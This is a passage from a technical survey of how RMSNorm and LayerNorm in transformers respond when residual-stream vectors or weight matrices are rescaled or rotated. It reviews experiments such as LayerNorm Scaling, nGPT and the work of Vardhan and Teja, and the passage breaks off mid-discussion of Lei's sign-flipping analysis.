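Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the output of the normalisation at layer l by 1/√l, so layer 16 receives an input a quarter of the usual size and layer 64 receives one an eighth of the usual size. The amount added to σ² in the formula above becomes σ_l/√l. If the standard deviation σ starts at 1, it reaches 8 at layer 64 instead of about 32.

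In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the method lowered the variance across layers and improved the training loss in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. Other groups have had mixed results. Franke and colleagues found it no better than their baseline in a 0.5-billion-parameter model, after tuning its learning rate. Their baseline already included weight decay, limits on the size of gradients and extra normalisation inside attention, so it may have had less to gain. In *LayerRoPE*, the method reduced the loss of a 6.7-billion-parameter model from 2.545 to 2.464.

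It is also unclear whether LayerNorm Scaling works for the intended reason. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth* (2025) compared models that gain layers during training with models that used LayerNorm Scaling. Altering the late layers of the LayerNorm Scaling models affected later computation less than the same change did in an ordinary pre-norm model. The method seemed to move computation into earlier layers, which is the opposite of what it was meant to do.

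The learned gains also counteract the scaling. In the 24-layer, 1.3-billion-parameter model that *LayerRoPE* examined, the fixed factor should have reduced the last layer's input to about 20% of the first layer's. After training, the factor and the gains in front of attention together never reduced it below about 75%, so the gains in the last layer must have grown to more than three times those in the first. This suggests that training favoured larger inputs to the late layers than the method prescribes, though it doesn't show why.

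### Keeping the stream at a fixed length

Normalised transformers prevent growth altogether. In one such design, nGPT, each sublayer's output h_a is first normalised, and the update is

h ← Norm(h + α(h_a − h))

where h is the stream and α is a learned rate for each coordinate. Here Norm divides a vector by its own length, so the stream always has length 1. The update also removes part of the old stream directly. With α = 0.05, it keeps 95% of the old vector and adds 5% of the new one before renormalising. Old information fades without any need for larger writes, so the reason for growth that the overwriting hypothesis proposes does not arise.

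Franke and colleagues compared nGPT with their own version, anGPT, which replaces many of the exact normalisations with fixed multipliers and so keeps the stream's length only approximately constant. They trained models of 0.5 billion parameters on 5 to 70 billion tokens. On average, a standard model needed about 1.4 times as much training as anGPT to reach the same loss, and about 1.3 times as much as nGPT. Each training step took 3% longer for anGPT than for the standard model, and almost 10% longer for nGPT. Franke and colleagues could not reproduce the fourfold to twentyfold speed-ups that nGPT's developers had reported.

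The comparison shows that a language model can train well without a growing stream. It does not isolate the benefit of a fixed length, because both designs also constrain the weight matrices and normalise the query and key vectors inside attention. In a separate test, normalising queries and keys in an otherwise standard model lowered the loss by 2.1%, compared with total improvements of 3.0% for nGPT and 3.8% for anGPT. Franke and colleagues ran most configurations only once and measured loss without testing the models on other tasks.

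### Is growth a defect or a useful code?

Sun and colleagues treat growth as a defect and expect models to improve when something restrains it. *LayerRoPE* argues that a large stream is useful as long as the model controls what each layer reads and writes. Its own method makes the stream longer. At 1.3 billion parameters, the learned schedule reduced what late sublayers read but amplified what they wrote, by 6 to 25 times from the first layer to the last. The paper compared it with standard pre-norm and LayerNorm Scaling:

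| Method, 1.3 billion parameters | Variance of the final stream, relative to pre-norm | Average accuracy on eight tasks | Perplexity on Lambada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 1 | 48.0% | 21.0 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | About 0.3 | 50.9% | 16.7 |
| Shared gains that vary with depth | 4 | 52.6% | 14.0 |

Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The variances come from separate, shorter training runs. Both alternatives outperform pre-norm, but one has a smaller residual stream norm than pre-norm and the other has a larger one, so the norm alone does not predict performance.

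A more extreme case is a looped model with 770 million parameters, which passes the stream through the same block of layers several times. The new gains let the norm of the repeated state reach about 10⁹, compared with about 10³ in the original. Perplexity still improved slightly, from 12.49 to 12.09.

Some of the disagreement disappears once we account for normalisation. Suppose a pre-norm stream grows by 4.5% per layer. If we divide the stream by 1.045 after every layer, and shrink each write to match, every sublayer receives the same normalised input as before. The stream now has a constant length, old information fades by about 4.3% per layer, and the model makes the same predictions. A growing stream and one of constant length can therefore carry out the same computation. They can still differ in how easily they train, because they need weights of different sizes to produce the writes.

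The two views conflict most clearly over very deep models. *LayerRoPE* trained narrow models, with a stream of 128 coordinates, at depths from 48 to 512 layers. LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, even with the learning rate tuned separately at each depth. Ordinary pre-norm models, trained at one shared learning rate, stopped improving after 256 layers. The method that lengthens the stream had the lowest loss at every depth and improved almost continuously up to 512 layers. This is hard to explain if a long stream itself makes deep layers ineffective.

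## Which changes of size does normalisation cancel?

In a pre-norm model, doubling the whole residual stream doesn't change the normalised input to the next sublayer. Tripling a single write to the stream does change it, because that write then makes up more of the sum. Whether normalisation cancels a change of size therefore depends on what the edit scales and where the next normalisation comes.

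### Scale invariance

A function is scale invariant if multiplying its input by any positive number c leaves its output unchanged. Heo, Chun and colleagues (2020) use this definition in *AdamP*, a paper on training methods. RMSNorm satisfies it because multiplying x by c multiplies the root mean square by |c|:

RMSNorm(cx)ᵢ = gᵢ · c xᵢ / (|c| · RMS(x))

Multiplying x by a positive c leaves RMSNorm's output unchanged, because c/|c| is 1. If c is negative, c/|c| is −1 and the output changes sign. In particular, RMSNorm(−x) = −RMSNorm(x), so reversing a vector reverses the next sublayer's input without changing the vector's norm. LayerNorm's output is also unchanged by a positive c, but a negative c reverses all of it except the learned offset.

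The cancellation is slightly inexact because the model divides by √(RMS(x)² + ε), where ε is a small constant, rather than by RMS(x) alone. If ε is 10⁻⁵, a vector with a root mean square of 1 comes out 0.0005% shorter than it would without the constant, and one with a root mean square of 0.01 comes out about 5% shorter. The constant therefore matters only for very short vectors, and lengthening the residual stream vector reduces its effect.

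### Radial and transverse changes

Most edits add a vector v to the stream x instead of multiplying x by a number. Any such v splits into a part that lies along x and a part t at right angles to it:

v = a x + t, where a = (x · v) / ‖x‖²

The first part is the radial change and the second is the transverse change. The edited stream is (1 + a)x + t. If a is above −1, the stream turns by an angle θ, where

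tan θ = (‖t‖ / ‖x‖) / (1 + a)

*Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) uses the ratio on the right to bound the change in the normalised vector. If t is zero and a is above −1, the angle is zero and normalisation cancels the edit, however large it is. If a is below −1, the radial part reverses the vector.

Adding (0, 0, 0, 4) to (9, 3, 3, 1) gives a = 0.04 and a transverse part of length 3.98. The tangent of the angle turned is 0.398/1.04, which gives the earlier figure of 21 degrees. The vector grew by 11%, but the radial part alone would have lengthened it by only 4%. The transverse part added the rest, so a rise in norm does not show that an edit was mostly radial.

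The radial part also affects how far the transverse part turns the stream. A transverse change 20% as long as x turns the stream by 11.3 degrees if the part along x stays the same, by 5.7 degrees if the edit also doubles that part, and by 21.8 degrees if the edit halves it.

For small edits, there is a simpler formula. With gains of 1, RMSNorm(x) is √d · x/‖x‖. To first order, adding v changes 1/‖x‖ to (1 − a)/‖x‖, so

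RMSNorm(x + v) ≈ √d · (x + v)(1 − a) / ‖x‖ ≈ √d · (x + v − a x) / ‖x‖ = √d · (x + t) / ‖x‖

The change in the output is therefore (√d/‖x‖) t. The radial part has dropped out and the transverse part remains. Written as a matrix, the derivative is

(√d / ‖x‖) (I − x̂x̂ᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and x̂ is x/‖x‖. Lei (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block*, derives this formula and limits its error. For an edit up to 10% as long as x, the approximation is off by at most 3.7% of the output's norm. Lei then uses it to argue that, in a simplified block, flipping the signs of weights has 2.75 times as much transverse effect as changing their sizes.

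The formula has two factors, which *Transforming Rank* (2026) studies separately. One rescales by √d/‖x‖, and the other removes the direction of x. LayerNorm also removes the fixed direction (1, 1, …, 1), so adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't change its output, though it generally changes RMSNorm's. For example, adding 2 to every coordinate of (9, 3, 3, 1) gives (11, 5, 5, 3). LayerNorm produces the same output for both vectors, but RMSNorm's two outputs point 10.3 degrees apart.

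The factor of 1/‖x‖ also scales gradients during training. McClendon and colleagues point out that the gradient passing back through a normalisation layer is inversely proportional to the stream's root mean square. If a token's stream is twice as long, the same incoming gradient reaches it at half the strength. The stream's length can therefore affect how the model learns even when it makes almost no difference to the next sublayer's input.

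### Scaling coordinates by different amounts

Some edits multiply different coordinates by different factors, for example by amplifying selected coordinates or rescaling individual rows of the matrix that produced the vector. Zhang and Sennrich noted that when RMSNorm directly follows a matrix, it cancels a rescaling of the whole matrix but not of individual weight vectors.

Lei gives a bound on how much gets through. Let sᵢ be the factor for coordinate i, with no factor below zero, and let pᵢ = xᵢ²/‖x‖² be that coordinate's share of the squared norm. Use these shares as weights to calculate the mean and standard deviation of the factors. Then

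relative change in the RMSNorm output ≤ standard deviation / mean

The right-hand side is the factors' coefficient of variation. If all the factors are equal it is zero, and RMSNorm cancels the scaling completely.

The bound follows from the angle between the old vector and the new one. The cosine of that angle is the weighted mean divided by √(mean² + standard deviation²), so the tangent of the angle is the coefficient of variation. The relative change is the straight-line distance between the two normalised vectors as a fraction of their length, which is never more than the tangent. If the coefficient of variation is 10%, the actual change is 9.96%.

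Doubling one coordinate of (9, 3, 3, 1) has these effects:

| Coordinate doubled | Share of squared norm | Increase in norm | Coefficient of variation | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 81% | 85% | 21.7% | 12.2° |
| 3 (either one) | 9% | 13% | 26.3% | 14.7° |
| 1 | 1% | 1.5% | 9.9% | 5.6° |

Doubling the largest coordinate increases the norm most, but doubling a medium-sized one changes the vector's direction more. When one coordinate dominates, the vector already points mostly along it, so enlarging it barely changes the direction.

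Massive activations are an extreme case. In the fully trained Pythia model, three coordinates made up 99% of the squared norm at the attention sink. Doubling all three would nearly double the norm and turn the vector by only about 3 degrees, but it would roughly halve every other coordinate after normalisation. If a later sublayer relies on those other coordinates, this small turn could matter a great deal.

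The condition that no factor is negative is necessary. If every factor is −1, the standard deviation is zero, but the output reverses.

### Why a larger write changes the direction of the stream

Suppose that the stream has norm 10 and a sublayer makes a write of norm 2 at right angles to it. The tangent of the turn is 2/10, so the stream turns by 11.3 degrees. The table shows what happens if an edit changes either length:

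| Edit | Stream before the write | Write | Norm of the sum | Turn caused by the write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 10.2 | 11.3° |
| Double the stream | 20 | 2 | 20.1 | 5.7° |
| Triple the write | 10 | 6 | 11.7 | 31.0° |
| Double both | 20 | 4 | 20.4 | 11.3° |

If an edit doubles the length of the residual stream vector, normalisation cancels the change only for the first sublayer after the edit. That sublayer receives the same normalised input as before and produces the same output. But the output is now added to a vector twice as long, so it changes the vector's direction only about half as much. The sum therefore points in a different direction than it would have without the edit, and the next sublayer receives a different input even after normalisation.

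Tripling the write raises the norm of the sum by only 14%, while doubling the stream raises it by 97%. But tripling the write rotates the sum by almost 20 degrees, compared with less than 6 for doubling the stream. Normalisation cancels the change in norm but not the rotation, so tripling the write has the larger effect on the next sublayer's input.

Normalisation fully cancels only a change that scales everything in the stream by the same factor. Scaling a single write keeps that write's direction the same, but the next layer normalises the whole stream, and the stream's direction usually does change. When the write is at right angles to the stream, for example, scaling it shifts the stream at right angles too.

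The same reasoning gives the results for particular edits. The next table assumes a pre-norm model that uses RMSNorm, has no biases and keeps its embedding and output matrices separate:

| Edit | Does the model's output change? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Double the stream at an early layer | Yes | Every later write counts half as much |
| Double the stream just before the final normalisation | No | The normalisation divides the factor out |
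| Double the output matrix | Yes | Every token's score doubles |
| Double one matrix that writes to the stream | Yes | Its write doubles and the sum turns |
| Double the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream | No | The stream is twice as long everywhere |
| Double a value matrix | Yes | The attention write doubles |
| Double a query or key matrix | Yes | The attention scores double |
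| Double a query matrix and halve the matching key matrix | No | The two factors cancel in the score |

### Scaling the stream

Doubling the stream at one layer has the same effect as halving every write after that layer. Both changes produce the same ratio between the old stream and the new writes, so each later normalisation gives the same result. The earlier the doubling, the more writes it weakens. If the doubling comes after the last write, it weakens none, and the final normalisation cancels it completely.

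Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) examine extreme scaling in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*. Textual inversion teaches an image generator a new concept, such as a particular dog, by learning an embedding for one new token without changing the model. The learned embeddings often had norms above 20, compared with about 0.4 for ordinary tokens. The generator's text encoder is a pre-norm transformer, so these long vectors enter the residual stream at the first layer.

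Because each sublayer reads a vector of standard size, its write cannot exceed some maximum length B. A stream of norm ‖x‖ greater than B can therefore turn by at most arcsin(B/‖x‖) in one step. If the starting norm is also greater than the sum S of all the later maximums, the total turn, in radians, is at most

(π/2) · S / (‖x‖ − S)

The limit approaches zero as the starting norm grows, so a sufficiently long vector passes through the model with almost the same direction.

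Ordinary streams do not meet the condition for this second bound. Between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, the norm grew about 4.9 times, so the writes must have totalled at least 3.9 times the starting norm. If S is 4 times the starting norm, the bound applies only when an edit lengthens the stream more than fourfold. Lengthening it tenfold would limit the total turn to 60 degrees, and a hundredfold to just under 4 degrees. The bound is therefore of little use for smaller changes such as doubling.

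In the text encoder, each block turned the stream by an average of 21.3 degrees with the long embeddings, and by 33.5 degrees with embeddings that a new method had held to an ordinary norm. The long embeddings had a norm about 50 times larger, but the stream turned only 36% less. The two methods also learned embeddings that point in different directions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. The averages also cover all the layers, and the relative difference in norm may shrink as each block adds its output to the stream.

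Kim, Park and colleagues also found that scaling up a token's embedding can hide the token's position. Their encoder adds a position vector to each embedding before the first layer, so lengthening only the embedding makes the position vector a smaller part of the sum. They trained a small classifier to identify a token's position from the first normalised vector. It was always right for ordinary embeddings, became much less accurate as they scaled an embedding beyond its usual size, and almost always failed on the long learned embeddings. Models with rotary position embedding do not have this particular problem because they do not add position vectors to the stream.

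### The final normalisation

The final normalisation does not cancel scaling applied after it. Doubling the output matrix, for example, doubles every token's score. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling the scores changes these to 87%, 12% and 2%. The most likely token stays the same, so a model that always picks the top token would write the same text, but its loss and any text it samples at random would change.

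Adding a vector to the stream just before the final normalisation can change the model's confidence in a similar way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studies neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small and Llama 2 7B that write mostly in directions to which the output matrix barely responds. These neurons have little direct effect on the scores, but they lengthen the stream, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else in it. If the added vector is as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the other components shrink by 29%, and so do the scores. In the example above, the top token's probability would fall from 67% to 58%.

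These neurons affect the output through the norm, even though normalisation removes the norm itself. Restoring the stream to its old length after this write would change nothing, because the final normalisation rescales the stream anyway.

### Scaling matrices that write to the stream

Two matrices in each layer write directly to the stream: the output matrix of the attention sublayer and the last matrix of the MLP, called the down-projection. Tripling either one triples its write for every token. As in the worked example, this changes the direction of the stream unless the write is parallel to it. Locate-and-edit methods usually change the down-projection, so normalisation does not protect the model if repeated edits make that matrix much larger.

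Research on training methods often treats weight matrices as scale invariant, which is accurate for many image networks. Heo and colleagues calculate that 95.5% of the parameters in ResNet18, an image classifier, are scale invariant because a normalisation layer directly follows them. In a pre-norm transformer, the model adds the output of a matrix W to the residual stream x before normalising, so Norm(x + cWu), where u is the input to W and c is a scaling factor, does not in general equal Norm(x + Wu).

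In *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, a preliminary report on a training method, Li (2026) assumes that multiplying a weight matrix by a positive number does not change the loss. Li calls this a strong idealisation and says that biases, residual connections and the last unnormalised layer, among other things, make it inexact.

If the assumption were exactly true, the gradient for a matrix would be at right angles to the matrix, because scaling the matrix would not change the loss. Li measured the cosine between the two in small GPT-style models and found averages within 0.0003 of zero. This is weak evidence for the assumption, because random directions in matrices of that size typically have cosines of only 0.001 to 0.003, and averaging over 24 matrices brings the result closer to zero.

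*How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization* (2026) reports a more direct test on a 124-million-parameter model similar to Llama. Rescaling 60 matrices, including those that write to the residual stream, changed the loss on the same text by at most 0.00025. However, the rescaling changed each matrix's norm by less than 0.1%, so the result does not apply to a matrix that an edit has doubled.

Another reason not to extrapolate from tests like these is that training tends to adjust the size of each matrix until a small increase or decrease no longer lowers the loss. The loss then responds only slightly to small rescalings, even if a large one would do serious damage.

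If a sublayer computes Wu + b and someone doubles only W, the bias makes the write change direction as well as length. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) shows the separate effects of biases and the residual connection in small classifiers of three-dimensional shapes. A model made only of normalisation and attention easily learned to ignore the scale of its input, and its only remaining error came from a bias in its first projection. In a full transformer, the residual stream was another source of error. Training partly compensated by making the attention writes longer than the stream, which reduced the stream's influence on the result.

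### Scaling matrices that read from the stream

Normalisation cannot cancel a change in the size of a matrix that reads from the residual stream, because the matrix is applied after the normalisation. The normalisation's gains can be folded into the matrices that follow them, so doubling the gains has the same effect as doubling all of those matrices.

The result depends on what the sublayer does with the matrix's output. Doubling an attention head's value matrix doubles that head's write, just as doubling the part of the output matrix that serves the head would. In the MLPs of Llama models, with u as the normalised input, the write is

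W_down (σ(W_gate u) ⊙ W_up u)

where σ is a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Doubling W_up or W_down doubles the write. Doubling W_gate has a less regular effect, because σ is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for strongly positive ones. The coordinates of its output change by different factors, so the write changes direction as well as length.

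Query and key matrices affect where a head attends. The head multiplies the normalised stream by the query matrix at one token and by the key matrix at another, and the attention score is the dot product of the results. Doubling the query matrix doubles every score, and doubling both matrices multiplies the scores by four. The head then converts the scores into weights the same way the model converts its final scores into probabilities. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, doubling the query matrix raises the weight on the first token from 67% to 87%.

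Large query and key matrices can also make attention scores so large that a 16-bit format rounds nearly equal ones to the same number, which makes training unstable. In one of Li's experiments, the queries of a single head became extremely large after about 86,000 training steps. Without a limit on the matrix, training crashed at around that point.

Many recent models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, also normalise the queries and keys before calculating the attention scores. In these models, doubling the query or key matrix has no effect if that projection has no bias. The gains of the extra normalisation set the size of the scores.

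### Models that normalise sublayer outputs

Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so multiplying the MLP's down-projection matrix by three has no effect in these models. Editing the matrix can still change the direction of the vector the MLP adds to the stream, but it has little effect on the vector's length.

The gains of that output normalisation determine the write's length. If every gain is 0.1 and the stream has 4,096 coordinates, every write from that sublayer has norm 6.4, whatever the size of the matrix before the normalisation. Tripling the gains triples the write and changes the stream's direction, just as tripling the down-projection would in Llama.

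Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, found that these two kinds of gain also respond differently to weight decay. In the Gemma-style models they trained, with 0.5 billion parameters, weight decay improved the results when applied to gains directly in front of a matrix and made them worse when applied to gains with no matrix directly after them. This fits the algebra, because a matrix can make up for smaller gains in front of it, but nothing inside the sublayer can make up for smaller gains at the sublayer's output. However, the second group also included the gains on queries and keys, so the experiment does not measure the effect of the output gains alone.

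OLMo 2's sublayers read the raw stream. If the stream doubles for every token, the attention sublayer still writes the same vector, because OLMo 2 normalises its queries and keys, which keeps the attention weights the same, and the output normalisation cancels the doubling of the values. The MLP writes a different vector, because doubling the inputs to its non-linear function does not simply double the outputs. For inputs of 1 and −1, the function gives about 0.73 and −0.27. For inputs of 2 and −2, it gives about 1.76 and −0.24. The first output more than doubles and the second shrinks slightly, so the result points in a different direction. The output normalisation restores the length of the MLP's write but not its direction, so doubling the stream affects the next MLP's write in OLMo 2 but not in Llama.

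## Is changing direction more damaging than changing size?

Whether changing direction does more damage than changing size seems to depend on the model and the measure. The final normalisation in a pre-norm model removes the residual stream's length, so a change of length in the middle layers can do harm only if it becomes a change of direction before that point. This suggests that changing direction directly should do more damage. In two families of LayerNorm models, it damaged the loss more than rescaling did, by a factor of more than 40 for the smallest changes. But rescaling did more damage on a grammar test, and it damaged the loss more in the only RMSNorm model compared. Most of this evidence comes from two 2026 preprints, which used small models or random weights.

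### Making the two changes the same size

Turning a vector by 10 degrees moves its tip by 17% of its length, while lengthening it by 10% moves the tip by 10%. If the rotation does more harm, that could be because it is the larger change. Vardhan and Teja (2026) removed this difference in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* by keeping the distance δ between the old and new vectors the same for both kinds of edit.

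Multiplying a vector h by α moves it by |α − 1| · ‖h‖, so the factor has to be

α = 1 ± δ/‖h‖

where a random choice decides between stretching and shrinking. Rotating h by an angle θ without changing its norm moves it by 2‖h‖ sin(θ/2), so the angle has to be

θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

The rotation goes towards a random direction at right angles to h.

They applied one kind of change or the other to every token at each of layers 8 to 15 in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. The norm of the stream in those layers is typically between 15 and 25. They then measured the loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia, using five random seeds. Without any change, the loss was 4.107. The factors and angles in this table are for a vector of norm 20:

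| Distance δ | Rescaling factor | Rotation | Rise in loss from rescaling | Rise in loss from rotation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 or 1.05 | 3° | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 or 1.1 | 6° | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 0.75 or 1.25 | 14° | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 or 1.5 | 29° | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 |
| 15 | 0.25 or 1.75 | 44° | 4.600 | 7.718 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0 or 2 | 60° | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

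At a distance of 5, rescaling doubled the model's perplexity and rotation multiplied it by about 43. The ratio between these effects falls at larger distances, partly because rotation can do little further damage. A model that gave each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8. Rotation had already raised the loss to 11.2 at a distance of 10 and barely raised it at larger distances, so the ratios at small distances are more informative.

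The matching also fails at the largest distance. The formula for α requires δ to be smaller than the norm, and Vardhan and Teja state that this held throughout. But a distance of 20 is larger than many norms in the range of 15 to 25. For a vector of norm 15, the shrinking factor is 1 − 20/15, or −0.33, which reverses the vector. Normalisation doesn't cancel a reversal, so some of the damage listed under rescaling in the table probably came from the change in direction.

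### How does rescaling do any harm?

Normalisation removes a change of length from the next sublayer's input, so the harm begins only when the model adds that sublayer's output to a residual stream of the wrong length.

Suppose the stream has norm 20 and the next write has norm 6, at right angles to it. The write turns the unedited stream by 16.7 degrees. It turns the stream by 21.8 degrees if an edit has first shrunk the norm to 15, and by 13.5 degrees if an edit has stretched it to 25. These edits leave the stream 3 to 5 degrees from its unedited direction. A rotation that moved the stream the same distance, 5 units, would put it 14 degrees off before any sublayer read it.

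Repeating the edit at eight layers makes shrinking more dangerous because each edit moves the stream by a fixed distance instead of a fixed percentage. If we ignore what the layers add in between, shrinking the stream's norm by 5 four times would take it from 20 to zero and erase everything the early layers had added.

Vardhan and Teja tracked how far the altered stream was from the normal one at each layer, for edits with a distance of 5:

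| Layer | Distance after rotation | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| 11 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| 15 | 35.9 | 12.7 |
| 20 | 78.4 | 26.2 |
| 23 | 123.8 | 38.9 |

Without any response from the layers, eight independent displacements of 5 would add up to about 14. At layer 15, the rescaled stream was about that far from normal, while the rotated stream was two and a half times as far. The layers between 8 and 15 had therefore amplified the rotations. The edits stopped at layer 15, and both distances roughly tripled by the end of the model, so most of the relative difference between the two kinds of edit arose within the edited layers.

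### Subject-verb agreement

The same model gave the opposite ranking on a test of grammar. BLiMP is a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". The model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. On 200 pairs about subject-verb agreement, the unedited model scored 89.5%.

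| Distance δ | Accuracy after rescaling | Accuracy after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

At a distance of 5, rescaling lowered the score by 20.4 percentage points and rotation lowered it by 1.6. On a test of this size, 1.6 points is about three sentence pairs.

After rotation at a distance of 10, the model's loss was worse than uniform guessing, but it still chose the right sentence in the agreement test 77% of the time. The test only compares two nearly identical sentences, so a model can give both very low probabilities and still rank them correctly. The 77% score therefore doesn't show that a rotated model could still write grammatically.

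It is harder to explain why rescaling did so much damage here. Vardhan and Teja propose that the norm encodes a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, which a model needs in order to match a verb with its subject. They found a correlation of 0.142 between norm and depth. Rescaling reduced it to 0.036, and rotation only to 0.126.

This is weak support. A correlation of 0.142 means that depth accounts for only about 2% of the variation in norm. Changing the norms at random would also weaken any correlation with them, whether or not the model uses the information, and no sublayer in Pythia receives the norm directly. A simple classifier trained to recognise parts of speech scored 81.6% from the direction alone and 29.7% from the norm alone, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

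The test procedure could also have contributed. Each rescaling randomly stretches or shrinks the activations, and the paper does not specify whether both sentences in a pair received the same choices. If one sentence's activations were stretched and the other's shrunk, the comparison would partly measure that difference instead of grammar.

### Repairing attention and normalisation

To find out how the damage spreads, Vardhan and Teja ran Pythia-410M normally and saved the outputs of some of its components. They then ran it again with edits of distance 5 and replaced those components' outputs with the saved ones. If replacing a component's output lowered the loss, that component had been carrying some of the damage.

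| Outputs restored | Damage from rotation that this removed | Damage from rescaling that this removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 28.4% (1.03 of loss) | 15.2% (0.10) |
| LayerNorm, layers 8 to 15 | 13.7% (0.49) | 29.9% (0.20) |

They conclude that direction acts mainly through attention and magnitude acts more through LayerNorm. The percentages are consistent with this, but restoring the LayerNorm outputs reduced the loss by a larger absolute amount after rotation than after rescaling.

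A simpler reading of the LayerNorm result is that the remaining damage, 70% of the total for rescaling and 86% for rotation, must come from the altered residual stream continuing into layer 16 and beyond. When the LayerNorm outputs are clean, every attention and MLP sublayer in layers 8 to 15 receives its normal input and writes its normal output to the stream. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the unexplained part passes through MLPs and residual connections, but the MLPs in the edited layers received clean inputs in this test.

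For rotation, restoring LayerNorm helped less than restoring attention alone, even though it gives both attention and MLP sublayers clean inputs. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that the MLPs partly correct a rotated stream when they receive it as input, and clean inputs prevent this.

### Do other models behave the same way?

In Pythia-1.4B, rotation raised the loss 56.8 times as much as rescaling at a distance of 2, and 6.0 times as much at a distance of 10. Both ratios are more than double the smaller model's. Vardhan and Teja suggest that direction may matter more in larger models, but caution that they compared only two sizes. The distances may also not be comparable between models, because the ratio rises as the edit gets smaller relative to the residual stream's norm. If the larger model's stream has a larger norm, the same distance would give a higher ratio.

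OPT-1.3B, another LayerNorm model, had a ratio of 32.7 at a distance of 2. But restoring attention helped more after rescaling (34.4%) than after rotation (27.0%), the reverse of the result in Pythia. So the link between direction and attention may be specific to Pythia, while the effect on loss is more general.

TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, was the exception on loss. At a distance of 2, rescaling its activations did about five times as much damage as rotating them. Vardhan and Teja think the type of normalisation is probably the cause, but both types cancel a positive rescaling, and it is not clear why LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean would reverse the result. The paper also gives no norms for TinyLlama, so a distance of 2 could be a much larger or smaller relative change than in Pythia. This one unexplained result does not establish a rule for RMSNorm models, but it is a reason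 not to assume that the Pythia ratios apply to them, and most current open models use RMSNorm.

The random rotations are a further limitation, because people who edit models usually choose a direction for a reason. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, rotated the stream towards chosen targets in two RMSNorm models. They asked each model to answer questions from 25 reasoning tasks directly, without writing out its steps. Before it answered, they rotated the stream once, at the last token of the prompt and in a late layer, and kept its norm the same. They built most of their targets from the model's own activations while it worked through the same question step by step:

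| Target of the rotation | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 52% |
| Towards states that had led to the correct answer and away from those that had not | 85% | 86% |
| The average of states that had not led to the correct answer | 9% | 16% |
| One average direction for the whole task | 46% | 50% |

Mehrafarin and Konstas used the correct answers to sort the states, so 85% is not a fair measure of what the model can do unaided. But all of these rotations preserved the norm, and their effects ranged from a large improvement to near-total failure. We therefore can't tell much about whether an edit is harmful from the fact that it preserves the norm.

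### Flipping the signs of weights

Lei studied a similar question for weights, comparing changes to their signs with changes to their sizes. The analysis uses a block with two matrices of random Gaussian weights:

y = W₂ ReLU(W₁x), followed by RMSNorm

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Lei compares two edits to W₁. The first flips the sign of each weight with a small probability p. The second keeps every sign and adds the same small amount c to each weight's absolute value. Flipping a weight w changes it by 2|w|, so flipping 1% of the weights changes W₁ by about 20% of its Frobenius norm. Lei chooses c so that the second edit is equally large.

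The calculation starts with a single neuron, whose input is z = Σ wⱼxⱼ. Adding c to the sizes of the weights changes z by c Σ sign(wⱼ)xⱼ. Each term has the same sign as the matching term in z, so the change tends to be large and positive when z is. For Gaussian weights, the correlation between the two is

E|w| / √E[w²] = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

Flipping the signs of some weights changes z by −2 times those weights' contribution to z. If a fraction p of the weights flip, the correlation between this change and z is −√p, so flipping 1% of the weights gives a correlation of only −0.1.

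Over many neurons, the squared correlation is the share of the change's squared length that is radial. This share is 2/π, or about 64%, for the change in sizes, and p, or 1%, for the flipped signs. ReLU then sets about half of the neurons to zero. Small changes rarely push a neuron across zero, so both edits lose about half of their squared length and their radial shares stay nearly the same. Multiplying by the random matrix W₂ approximately preserves angles and relative lengths, so it also changes the shares very little.

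RMSNorm then removes the radial part. It leaves 1 − 2/π of the change in sizes and 1 − p of the change in signs. As p approaches zero, the ratio between them approaches

1 / (1 − 2/π) = π/(π − 2) ≈ 2.75

Because this is a ratio of squared lengths, flipping signs turns the output about 1.66 times as far as the matching change in sizes.

Lei checked the result by simulating matrices with 2,048 rows and columns, using 20 seeds. With 1% of signs flipped, the measured ratio was 2.64 and the formula, including its corrections for a finite p, gave 2.61. With 10% flipped, the measured ratio was 2.30 and the formula gave 2.18.

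One comparison conflicts with the proof, which relies on W₂ leaving angles unchanged. Removing W₂ should therefore make almost no difference, but Lei takes the measured ratio without it, 3.60 at 1%, as evidence that the matrix is essential.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as a change of size. Adding the same amount to every weight's size is a special case that pushes each neuron mostly in the direction it was already going. Other changes of equal Frobenius norm have different radial shares:

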